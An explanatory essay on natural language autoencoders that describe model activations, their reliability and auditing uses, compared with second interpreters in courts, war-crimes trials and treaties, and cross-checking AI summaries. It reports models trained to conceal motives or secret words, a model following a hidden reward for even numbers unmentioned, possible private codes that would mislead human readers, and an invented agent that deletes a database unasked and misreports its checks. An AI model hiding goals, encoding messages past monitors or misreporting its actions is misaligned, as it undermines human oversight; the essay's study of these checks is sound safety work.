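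At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read texts that stopped at random points and list what a model would be "thinking about" there. One passage on Korean history stopped at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude noted that the model needed to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what the model was doing.

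The two copies then train together without the summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training rewards the ones that lead to the closest reconstructions. The reconstructor learns to make better estimates from whatever the verbalizer writes. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its starting style. Apart from that, both are trying to minimize the loss

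L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the description is true, or even readable.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L/V,

where V is the loss from ignoring the descriptions and always guessing the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the descriptions were no help.

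Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing it gives a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for each activation. If the reconstructor produces (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7), the error is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.1 for each. The FVE is 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8.

Real activations have thousands of numbers. For three Claude models, the starting summaries typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

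### How many of the claims are true

An FVE of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of a description's claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the text that the model was reading, so they used another Claude model to extract the claims about that text and check them against it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about general themes, 28% of claims that named a particular person or thing, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still on the right subject. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a real record that the text did not mention.

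These figures don't directly measure the accuracy of the most important claims, which are about what the model is planning or believes. Reading the transcript can't establish whether those claims are true.

The researchers also tried using the reconstructor as a checker. They deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on the right subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. But individual results varied so much that the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during joint training, even as reconstruction improved.

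The descriptions can still reveal information a reader would not get otherwise. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess facts about a text's author or origin, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. They worded each question in 32 ways, and with nearly every wording, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. It evidently had information that it could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and did better than Qwen3-8B did with either the text or the descriptions, so testing leading models this way would require harder questions.

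Bazzani and Mossing also made checkable claims substantially more accurate by adding a reward for true ones and a penalty for false ones, as assessed by a judge, during the last 50 rounds of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about an event for Korean-language students at Cornell, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one with the constant reward wrote of an academic event involving "Korean language or cultural participation". The researchers instructed the judge not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them.

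### Private codes between translator and back-translator

In back-translation, the second translator normally works independently of the first. A verbalizer and its reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might always write "the text is about ships" when the text is about trees, and the reconstructor might learn to treat "ships" as trees. The reconstruction would then be excellent even though the verbalizer's description would mislead every human reader.

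Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points, and translating them into French, all without changing the meaning. If the reconstructor had relied on secret signals in the exact words or their order, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction. They reduced the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. Condensing a description to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but that also removes information. In early experiments without Claude's starting summaries, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores went up. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce hidden codes.

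The French test would not necessarily catch the code in the example, because a translator would turn "ships" into *navires* and a reconstructor that can process French might still decode that as trees. A better test uses a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this with small models and artificial texts whose facts were all known. Private codes appeared in all five runs of ordinary training. To measure them, Dingeto changed single claims in the descriptions and recorded how often the reconstruction got noticeably worse. When the changed claim was part of a code, this happened 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor but only 8% to 23% of the time with an independent one. Changing true claims still worsened the independent reconstructor's output, so it was not simply worse at using the descriptions.

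That shows codes can arise without anyone intending them, but the models were tiny and the texts came from fixed templates. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an outside model rewrite a publicly released autoencoder's descriptions while keeping their meaning. Rewriting lost only 2.1% of the difference between a correct description and one of another activation. This agrees with Anthropic's result, but it has the same weakness as the paraphrase test.

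### Editing the description to see what changes

Reconstruction is one piece of evidence that the descriptions mean something. Anthropic's researchers found more by editing descriptions and watching how the model behaved. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation, a technique called steering. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time,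 and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The edit had put the word "mouse" into the description, so it may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They took this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. But the setting was fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

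Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the edit may have acted on the model much like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but the activation could represent the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer rather than a belief.

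The most convincing check used evidence from outside the model, in its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language, often long before the model switched languages and before the prompt gave any obvious reason to. The researchers suspected that the model had learned this from examples in which somebody had translated a foreign-language question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

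### A verbalizer that started from false descriptions

Joint training starts from Claude's guesses, so the final descriptions might reflect what Claude expected more than what the activations contain. Other researchers tested this later in 2026 by changing the guesses. They used Anthropic's published code with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small and old model, and 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. With normal guesses, their autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

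First they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, a view Qwen is unlikely to hold. The verbalizer learned to end every description with this sentence, but joint training removed it completely within 100 rounds, about 12% of the total. The researchers think this happened because descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

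They then asked Claude to write a love of Carthage into its summaries in a way that would be hard to remove. One summary compared an unfinished list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds only 0.6% did. At the end, two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it. Neither showed any affection for it, and one seemed to mean Carthage College. These results are reassuring because they show that joint training can remove an opinion that came from Claude rather than from the model under study.

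In the last experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. When the text was an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. It didn't follow the instruction perfectly, since it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

The table compares this autoencoder with the normal one. To measure plausibility, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each claim was true of its text, with partial credit allowed.

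| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before joint training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before joint training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that began with falsehoods still made implausible claims 99.3% of the time, but its final reconstruction score was 0.68, close to the normal autoencoder's 0.70. The scores alone gave no reason to prefer one to the other. Joint training also made the normal autoencoder's claims less plausible, whereas Anthropic had found little change in its own models.

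The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Both verbalizers usually quoted the last word correctly, and earlier research had found that the final paragraph, which describes that word, matters far more to reconstruction than the others. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on final paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

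The other explanation is that the false claims carry information. Claude's false claims depended on the text, so a textile advertisement would have led to different ones than a recipe. A reconstructor could learn which kinds of false claim go with which kinds of text, much as it could learn that "ships" means trees. The experiment with final paragraphs supports the first explanation, but both could be partly right.

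Applying these percentages to Anthropic's own tools would be a mistake. The normal autoencoder in this study was far less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE, at 0.61. A larger model and more data might also correct more of the errors from a bad start. Nobody would deliberately start a real autoencoder on false descriptions, but Claude's honest guesses about a model's thoughts can also be wrong, and a high FVE would not reveal the error.

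### Picking out an activation without describing it

A good round trip shows that the text carried information about the activation, but not that the words mean what a person would take them to mean. Šekrst and Geld explain why with an invented description, in which the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and represents a decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score, even though the second claim is what a person investigating the model would care about.

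Denamganaï measured the difference between picking out an activation and describing it correctly. Given a correct description and one from a different conversation, the reconstructor from a released autoencoder chose the correct one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the right conversation with one false claim, it chose the correct one only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The second figure comes from just 35 comparisons and could well be chance. A human reader would have a harder task, because the reconstructor's choices were compared with the true activation, which people cannot read.

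Dingeto's audit of a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B supports the same conclusion. Changing a specific claim to a false one noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims. This is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. Still, paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on the reconstruction, while hiding their main content words made it far worse, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

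More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more informative. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several kinds of useful information in them, including the period in which a book was written and the method the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem. All improved during the first 100 rounds of joint training. After that, the information about period and method got worse even though reconstruction kept improving, presumably because other details were more useful to the reconstructor.

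### Leads for other methods to confirm

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes rather than taking them literally, and using them to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test by other methods. With the Russian answers, for example, the descriptions suggested what to look for, and researchers confirmed it in the training data.

Some experimental evidence supports this use. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and had AI agents investigate it without access to its training data. Agents with the autoencoder identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, and agents with other tools in less than 3%. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models. Descriptions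 of the difference between their activations revealed the word for most of the models. In both studies, the researchers knew the right answer because they had trained it into the models.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to confirm hypotheses is easiest to follow where it is least needed. Ordinary behaviour can be tested, but there may be no independent way to confirm that a real model has a hidden goal or suspects that it is being tested. They are right that a description alone should not count as proof in such cases. It can still help investigators decide where to look, which is useful when they have thousands of pages of transcripts and no theory. But confirmation often requires the training data or the model's internals, and for most leading models only the developer has these.

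Dingeto proposes changing the model to make some claims easier to confirm. During training, extra components make it more likely to store chosen facts in a form that a probe, a simple separate classifier, can read from the activations. An auditor can then compare the verbalizer's claims with the probe's output. In a test with a small model, an attacker rewrote descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible, and the probe was still good at distinguishing the lies from true claims. The method works only for facts that somebody chose in advance, so it could not have uncovered the problem with the Russian answers.

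### Naming an influence without showing that it mattered

Suppose a user tells a model which answer they prefer, and the model gives that answer. A description of the model's activations may correctly mention the user's preference. An auditor would also want to know whether the model would have answered differently if the user had not stated one.

Sood tested two released autoencoders on this in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*. Each model answered survey questions with and without an influence, such as a remark that most people had chosen a particular option. Sood trained a simple classifier to predict three things from the words in the descriptions. The scores below range from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction).

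| What the classifier had to predict | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer the model gave | At least 0.98 |
| The option the influence favoured | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Whether the influence changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

Knowing only the model's answer gave about the same score on the last question, so the descriptions added almost nothing. The activations did contain more information, since a probe that read them directly scored 0.86 for remarks about what most people chose and 0.68 for opinions from an invented person. The descriptions did much better on another set of questions, but that set had only 32 distinct claims, and the repeated wording probably made prediction easier.

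Sood suspects that training gives the verbalizer no reason to report whether the influence changed the answer. Adding a true sentence about this helped the reconstructor no more than adding a false one. Sood also tested a language model as a judge of the descriptions by planting a telltale word in every description of a case where the influence had worked. The judge picked the right description from a pair only 43% of the time for one autoencoder and 70.5% for the other. If such a judge finds no sign of an influence in a description, it may have missed it.

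*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in more ordinary behaviour. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model Gemma misstated what a short piece of code did. Two of the code's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one attempt. The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Neither an autoencoder's descriptions nor two other tools for reading activations improved its predictions.

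The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when changing the feature did alter the behaviour, they explicitly identified the feature as the cause only 0.6% of the time. Anyone who can run the model can check whether the feature affects the behaviour more directly by changing the prompt and asking again.

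## A second interpreter in court and in diplomacy

Unlike a model's activations, a human language usually has other speakers who can check an interpreter's work, and courts and governments often pay one of them to do so.

A second interpreter may take turns with a colleague, only watch for mistakes, or work for the other side in a dispute. The table shows how each arrangement usually works in American courts.

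| | Team interpreters | Check interpreter | Separate interpreters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they work for | The court | Usually one party | Each for a different party |
| What they hear | The speaker and each other | The speaker and the official interpreter | The speaker, but not always each other |
| How an error comes up | They confer and offer a joint correction | The checker speaks up or tells the lawyer, who objects | One side's interpreter tells its lawyer, who objects |
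| Who decides | The team if it agrees, otherwise the judge | The judge | The judge |
| What enters the record | The agreed correction | The official rendition, the objection and any ruling | The rendition the court treats as official, and any ruling |

### Taking turns

Courts use teams mainly because interpreters get tired. Indiana Courts warn in a commentary on their rules that performance drops steeply after 30 minutes of continuous work. The National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT, 2026) wants a team whenever a hearing may need more than 30 minutes of simultaneous interpreting (talking while the speaker talks) or 60 minutes of consecutive interpreting (talking while the speaker pauses). It suggests swapping roles every 15 to 20 minutes.

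The interpreter who is not speaking listens to both languages, looks up terms and signals to the other when something seems wrong. If the error is serious, either of them asks the judge for permission to confer. They decide together whether the record needs correcting and, if it does, announce the correction on the team's behalf.

This is quick and spares the active interpreter embarrassment, but the court hears only what the two have agreed, and doesn't learn whether they disagreed at first or how sure they are. NAJIT also advises teams to settle on translations of recurring terms before the hearing. That keeps the testimony consistent, but if they settle on a wrong word, neither is likely to correct it.

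### Checking for one side

Check interpreters are common at depositions, where lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial, normally without a judge in the room. According to ACC, an association of company lawyers, the party defending a deposition often hires one when the stakes are high. For trials, the Gillis Long Desk Manual's *Challenging Interpreter Competence*, written for legal aid lawyers in Louisiana, recommends that a lawyer who doubts the court's interpreter hire another qualified one to monitor the work, or ask for an audio recording if that is impossible.

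Some interpreters dislike the role. In NAJIT's *When Your “Check Interpreter” Becomes Your “Team Interpreter”* (2019), Janis Palma describes arriving at a deposition to find that the check interpreter was a friend, whom Palma asked to sit close by. The case concerned an electrical accident, and the friend whispered the word people in South Texas use for "energy" and wrote down technical verbs. Palma was delighted and urges colleagues to turn every check interpreter into a teammate.

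The testimony was probably more accurate as a result. But a checker who helps choose the words is no longer in a good position to criticize them. Whispered corrections also don't appear in the transcript, so the lawyer who paid for the check might never find out how much help the official interpreter needed.

### Who settles a disagreement

The National Center for State Courts' *Model Judges Bench Book on Court Interpreting* (2006) sets out a procedure, taken from New Jersey, for handling a challenge to an interpretation when the judge doesn't know the language. The judge first sends the jury out. If a team is interpreting, its members confer, and the judge accepts any correction they agree on. If the interpreter stands by the original version, the judge presumes it is right, and the challenger has to prove otherwise.

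The judge then considers whether the disputed words matter enough to pursue. If they do, the simplest remedy is to ask the witness to clarify them. If this doesn't help, the judge can hear the interpreter and experts from both sides, and play back a recording if the court made one. The judge decides which version is correct, amends the record if necessary and tells the jury.

The New York State-Federal Judicial Council's *Interpreters in Federal and New York State Courts* (2025) recommends much the same, and adds that the witness should not hear the argument either. It also advises lawyers to object immediately, which they can do only if someone on their side has understood the original.

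The bench book's suggested instructions tell jurors who know the language being interpreted to disregard the original and rely on the official English, even if they think the interpreter has made a mistake. Otherwise they would decide the case on evidence that the other jurors had not heard and the lawyers could not answer.

### Monitors at Nuremberg and Tokyo

The trial of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg in 1945–46 was the first major international event to use simultaneous interpretation. Gaiba, in *Interpretation at the Nuremberg Trial*, describes three teams of 12 interpreters, who worked between English, French, German and Russian. Court monitors checked their accuracy and could ask for a recess to replace a failing interpreter. According to PBS, a monitor flashed a yellow light at speakers who were talking too fast and a red one when they needed to stop and repeat themselves.

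Defendants objected to translations too. Hermann Göring knew English well and repeatedly told the American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, that the German version of a question was inaudible or inadequate. Jackson then had to rephrase, which gave Göring time to think. In the best-known exchange, Jackson produced a document as proof that Germany had planned in 1935 to liberate the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarized. Göring pointed out that the German words, *Freimachung des Rheins*, referred to clearing the river Rhine, and Jackson withdrew the document.

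Gaiba found that the interpreter had said "liberation of the Rhine", and that Jackson or his staff had changed "Rhine" to "Rhineland". Göring was therefore right about the river, but his explanation may still have been false. The phrase was the only item in a list of apparently ordinary war preparations that was in inverted commas, which made people suspect a euphemism, and knowing German was not enough to settle whether it was one.

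Gaiba also found that no record survives of exactly what the court heard from the interpreters. The official transcripts are polished versions, so historians can't use them to measure how well the monitors did.

At the Tokyo trial of Japanese leaders (1946–48), the Allies created three levels of language staff. According to Takeda's *Interpreting at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal* (2008), the interpreters were Japanese citizens, many of them from the Foreign Ministry, whose former chiefs were among the accused. Japanese Americans sat beside them and corrected them aloud, and white American officers announced rulings on disputed translations. *bilingualism and tokyo war crimes* (2010), a blog post about research on the trial, adds that once the language board had settled a disputed word, everyone had to use the board's version for the rest of the trial.

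Takeda studied the testimony of Hideki Tojo, the wartime prime minister. In each session, the monitors corrected an average of five or six errors and rephrased about nine renditions that seemed fine, so they probably looked busy and useful to the judges. More than 90% of these interventions concerned interpretation into Japanese, which none of the monitors' supervisors knew well.

The monitor with the weakest Japanese rephrased most often, about 15 times a session, compared with six for the one who had spent 15 years at school in Japan. Takeda suspects some rephrasing came from limited knowledge of Japanese or a wish to appear active. Some of the rephrasing did harm. When a prosecutor asked Tojo about offering China peace terms while Japanese troops occupied much of the country, a monitor added that this was "contradicting", and Tojo answered that there was no contradiction, though the prosecutor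 had never used the word. The interpreters hardly ever objected to the monitors' mistakes, probably because they felt their position didn't allow it.

Captain Edward Kraft, the language arbiter during this testimony, had studied elementary Japanese for a year. He spoke on five disputes, in four cases between four and 16 days after the question arose. One of the interpreters later said that the monitoring had nothing to do with interpreting and existed because the tribunal didn't fully trust the Japanese. Takeda concludes that the higher someone stood in the hierarchy, the less well they knew their second language. The Allies had therefore assigned decisions about language according to trust, and the people they trusted most were the least able to make them.

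### *Mendez v. State*

In 2009, police in Arkansas arrested Jose Luis Mendez on suspicion of attacking his former girlfriend, who said he had choked her until she lost consciousness. In a recorded interview in Spanish, a detective asked Mendez whether he had tried to kill her, and Mendez asked why he would. "Grabbing her by the neck?" said the detective. The prosecution's translation gave Mendez's reply as "I did that," and the defence's gave it as "I didn't do that."

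NAJIT's *Interpreter Error?* (2012) explains that the prosecution's translator heard *Yo lo hice* ("I did that") and the defence's translator heard *No lo hice* ("I didn't do that"), which differ by a single consonant. The prosecution's translator saw nothing particularly awkward in "I did that". The defence's translator thought the phrase sounded odd, looked at how Mendez built similar sentences elsewhere in the interview, and concluded that he had not admitted anything.

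The trial judge gave the jury both translations and let it choose. It convicted Mendez, who received a total of 60 years in prison.

The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the convictions. The prosecution's translator worked for the prosecutor's office and had failed the state's certification exam, whereas the defence's translator had passed. Baker (2011), in *Jose Luis Mendez v. State of Arkansas*, wrote for the court that the state's rules admit a translation only with the sworn statement of a qualified translator, so the jury should never have seen the prosecution's version. The error was too serious to ignore because the translation had presented Mendez's answer as an admission of guilt. (The court accepts some imperfect paperwork. Womack (2020), in *Garcia-Chicol v. State*, upheld the use of a translated letter whose accompanying affidavit had "substantially complied" with the rule.)

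The court used the translators' qualifications to decide which version the jury could see. It didn't say which translation was correct, and NAJIT stresses that nobody found either one wrong. If both translators had been qualified, the judge would have had to decide whether there was a genuine dispute about something important. If there was, the jury would still have had to choose between "I did that" and "I didn't do that".

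In that situation, the jury can tell from the two translations that one of them must be wrong, but has little to show which. The Arkansas Rules of Evidence help somewhat by letting a judge appoint a qualified translator whom neither side has chosen. That person could listen to the same recording, ideally without knowing which side had heard which answer.

### Whose interpreter?

Each translator in the Mendez case heard the answer that suited the side that hired them. Both may have been honest, since people may hear what they expect when a consonant is hard to make out.

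The danger is greater when the only interpreter is a police officer. Officers often interpreted in the American criminal cases described earlier. Tamura's (2023) doctoral thesis on those cases, *Police Interpreters in the United States*, found that most of the interpreters did not meet even minimum standards for the job, and that interpreting by officers raised especially many problems. An interpreter's qualifications made no significant difference to whether courts admitted the resulting statements. In disputes over word choice, courts admitted the statement 77.8% of the time.

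Cases that reach appeal may not be typical. But an officer who hopes for a confession has a reason to interpret a suspect's words as one, and in many of these interviews nobody else in the room knew both languages.

Courts have stricter rules for their own interpreters. The bench book rules out anyone who is a friend or relative of a party, may be a witness, has a stake in the outcome or helped to investigate the case. New York's judicial council says that interpreters should disclose any earlier involvement with the people in a case. No federal rule stops two defendants from sharing an interpreter, but the council warns that one defendant may later testify against the other, so it strongly prefers that interpreters work for the court from the start. A shared interpreter who has heard one side's private conversations with its lawyers might also accidentally reveal something to the other side.

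Strict rules are difficult to follow when few people speak the language. In a New York malpractice case, a woman who had lost vision in one eye spoke a dialect from Guizhou, in southwestern China. After a long search failed to find an interpreter, the trial judge appointed her daughter, who had interpreted at the appointments with the doctor. Wooten (2023), in *Zhiwen Yang v Harmon*, reversed the decision for the appeal court. A relative or witness may interpret only in exceptional circumstances, and the court must check four things:

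- whether the party has given enough information for a proper search;
- whether there has been an exhaustive search;
- whether this is the least biased person available;
- whether this person can translate objectively and word for word.

The family had never said exactly which dialect the mother spoke, so the search had little chance of succeeding. The daughter had promised to be impartial, and Wooten did not accuse her of lying. The concern was that she might fill gaps in her mother's testimony from her own memory, perhaps without noticing, which a stranger who knew the dialect less well could not do.

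NAJIT objects to giving each party its own interpreter because the interpreters would then serve the parties instead of the court. This is a good argument against letting a party's interpreter produce the official record, but it is less convincing against a party's checker, whose objections have no effect unless the judge accepts them. A defence checker has a strong reason to point out that "I didn't" was translated as "I did", but little reason to mention the opposite mistake. To catch both, the court also needs a checker who is neutral or works for the other side.

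### Each leader's interpreter

Each leader at a summit normally brings an interpreter, because diplomacy has no judge who can appoint a neutral one. In the usual American practice, each leader's interpreter translates that leader's words into the other language, so each government controls how its own words reach the other side. Its interpreter can also check the other interpreter's translation of the reply and speak up if something is missing. If the interpreters disagree, the speaker can say what he or she meant. Afterwards each government writes its own record of the meeting.

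Leaders sometimes give up the protection of a second interpreter. When Richard Nixon met Mao Zedong in Beijing on 21 February 1972, the only interpreter was Mao's, Tang Wensheng. The American memorandum of the conversation lists three Americans: Nixon, his adviser Henry Kissinger, and Kissinger's aide Winston Lord, who took notes. The State Department's interpreter, Chas Freeman, had travelled to Beijing but was not in the room.

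Relying on Tang had advantages. Tang spoke excellent English and was used to Mao's strong Hunan accent. Mao was ill and hard to understand, so an American interpreter might have done worse. But the American record of what Mao said is a record of Tang's English. If Tang had softened a remark, the Americans would have written down the softer version and had no reason to question it.

Donald Trump had even less protection at a dinner in Hamburg in July 2017. He talked to Vladimir Putin through Putin's interpreter because, according to the White House, the American interpreter at the dinner spoke Japanese, not Russian. No other American took part, so the US government had only Trump's recollection of the conversation.

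### Comparing the texts of a treaty

Treaties are easier to check, because both versions are on paper and nobody has to sign until the comparison is finished. Before the United States signs an agreement in two languages, State Department rules require the department's language office to certify that the texts have the same meaning in all substantive respects. Large conferences need more people. Six language groups, one for each official language, checked the draft of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for differences.

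Some differences between language versions of a treaty survive, and Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides for them. Texts that the parties have formally adopted as authentic are equally authoritative, unless the parties have agreed that one prevails. An ordinary translation doesn't have this status. The article presumes that terms have the same meaning in every authentic text. If a comparison reveals a difference that the normal rules of interpretation don't remove, the reader must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose.

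The International Court of Justice applied this rule in the *LaGrand* case in 2001. Two years earlier it had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay the execution of a German citizen, but Arizona executed him. The English text of the court's statute refers to provisional measures that "ought to be taken", which could mean they are only advice. The French text has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The court held that the measures were binding. It reasoned that it exists to settle disputes with binding decisions, which it could not do if states were free to ignore its orders while a case was pending.

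Article 79 lets the states concerned correct a text if they agree that it contains an error or that two authentic texts don't match. The corrected version is normally treated as if it had been the text from the start. For a treaty with many members, the official who keeps the original circulates a proposed correction and sets a deadline for objections. The procedure works well for slips that nobody wants to defend, but a state that benefits from the difference can refuse to agree that there is a mistake.

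### Wuchale and Waitangi

On 2 May 1889, Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia and the Italian envoy Pietro Antonelli signed a treaty at Wuchale in Amharic and Italian. Article 17 of the Amharic text said Menelik could use the Italian government's help in his dealings with other powers, while in the Italian text he consented to use it in all such dealings. Italy treated this as an obligation, and that October it notified the other European powers of the article in terms that made Ethiopia its protectorate.

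Menelik learned of the Italian claim in 1890, when the British and German governments answered his letters by telling him, in effect, to communicate through Italy. He protested and renounced the treaty in 1893. Italy invaded, and Ethiopia defeated the Italian army at Adwa in March 1896. Later that year, Italy signed a new treaty that cancelled the old one and recognized Ethiopia's independence.

The original treaty had declared that its two versions agreed perfectly and that both were official, but someone still needed to compare them. Antonelli knew Amharic and could do so, but he was negotiating for Italy, and historians disagree about whether he meant to deceive Menelik. Nobody Menelik could trust seems to have checked the Italian article carefully enough to warn him. Because both versions were official, each government could point to a genuine text that supported its position.

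The Treaty of Waitangi, between the British Crown and Māori chiefs in New Zealand, went wrong in a similar way. In the English text, the chiefs gave the Queen "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" and kept possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. The missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward translated it into Māori overnight on 4 February 1840. They used *kāwanatanga* (governorship) for what the chiefs gave up and *tino rangatiratanga* (roughly, full chiefly authority) for what the chiefs kept. A chief could reasonably conclude that he was accepting a governor, mainly to control the settlers, and would go on ruling his own people.

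Williams knew other words for sovereignty. A declaration of independence he had translated five years earlier used *kīngitanga* and *mana* for sovereign power and authority, and few chiefs would have signed away their *mana*. James Busby, Britain's representative in New Zealand, reviewed Williams's translation of the treaty and proposed changing a word, but Busby had helped draft the English text and wanted the chiefs to sign.

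The chiefs debated the treaty through Williams on 5 February. According to William Colenso, a missionary printer who was there, settlers in the crowd complained that Williams was not interpreting everything. Some settlers had land claims to protect, so they were hardly neutral either. The complaint didn't lead to a new comparison of the texts. About 40 chiefs signed the next day. More than 500 had signed by the end of the year, all but 39 of them on the Māori text.

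For well over a century, no official body was responsible for deciding what the two texts meant together. In 1975, New Zealand created the Waitangi Tribunal to hear Māori claims and gave it authority to determine the treaty's meaning from both texts. In 2014, the tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up sovereignty. The government replied that the Crown's sovereignty was not in question. Most of the tribunal's findings are not binding, so the government did not have to accept this one, even though the tribunal had compared the texts carefully and reached a clear result.

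### When a second interpreter helps

A checker can't do much without access to the source. At Nuremberg, Göring was sometimes given a German document to read while the interpreter had only an English translation and had to turn it back into German on the spot. The result was harsher than the original, and Göring complained that the interpreter was using strong expressions that the document did not contain. The interpreter might have agreed if someone had supplied the German document.

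The checker must also be independent of the translator and have a reason to object, which independence alone does not provide. Busby did not translate the treaty, but he had no more reason than Williams to tell the chiefs that they might be misunderstanding it. The interpreters at Tokyo could hear a monitor's mistakes but gained nothing by contradicting a superior.

Finally, someone has to be able to decide which interpreter is right, though that person doesn't have to know the language. A judge who can question the witness, hear from experts on both sides and play the recording may do better than an official with a year of elementary Japanese. But the judge can't decide by the interpreters' confidence alone, since both may sound equally sure.

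## A second model reading the same source

A second interpreter can double what a court spends on interpreting, but a second AI summary costs little and takes seconds. Anyone who has a model's raw reasoning can therefore ask several models to summarize it and compare the results. Each summarizer should work without seeing the others' summaries, or it may copy their mistakes.

### Comparing two lists of claims

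The checker breaks each summary into separate claims, compares the two lists, and sends every mismatch to a person who can check it against the source. In the invented example below, an agent has moved a company's customer records to a new database.

| What the agent did | Summarizer A | Summarizer B | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the records | Reports it | Reports it | The claim passes |
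| Left out 12 records that would not copy | Silent | Reports it | A person checks |
| Never compared the totals afterwards | "Compared the totals" | "Did not compare the totals" | A person checks |
| Deleted the old database without asking | Silent | Silent | Nobody notices |

The person has to look up two points instead of reading the whole source, but the comparison gives them no reason to look for the deleted database.

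*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used a similar procedure to look for errors in AI-written text. It compared verdicts from two models with an existing human label. When any of the three disagreed, two people examined the text independently, then held a second round on the cases where they differed. It also helps to hide who made each claim. Yeadon and colleagues did this when physicists and AI models disagreed about errors in physics solutions, so that the person settling the dispute could not simply side with the physicists.

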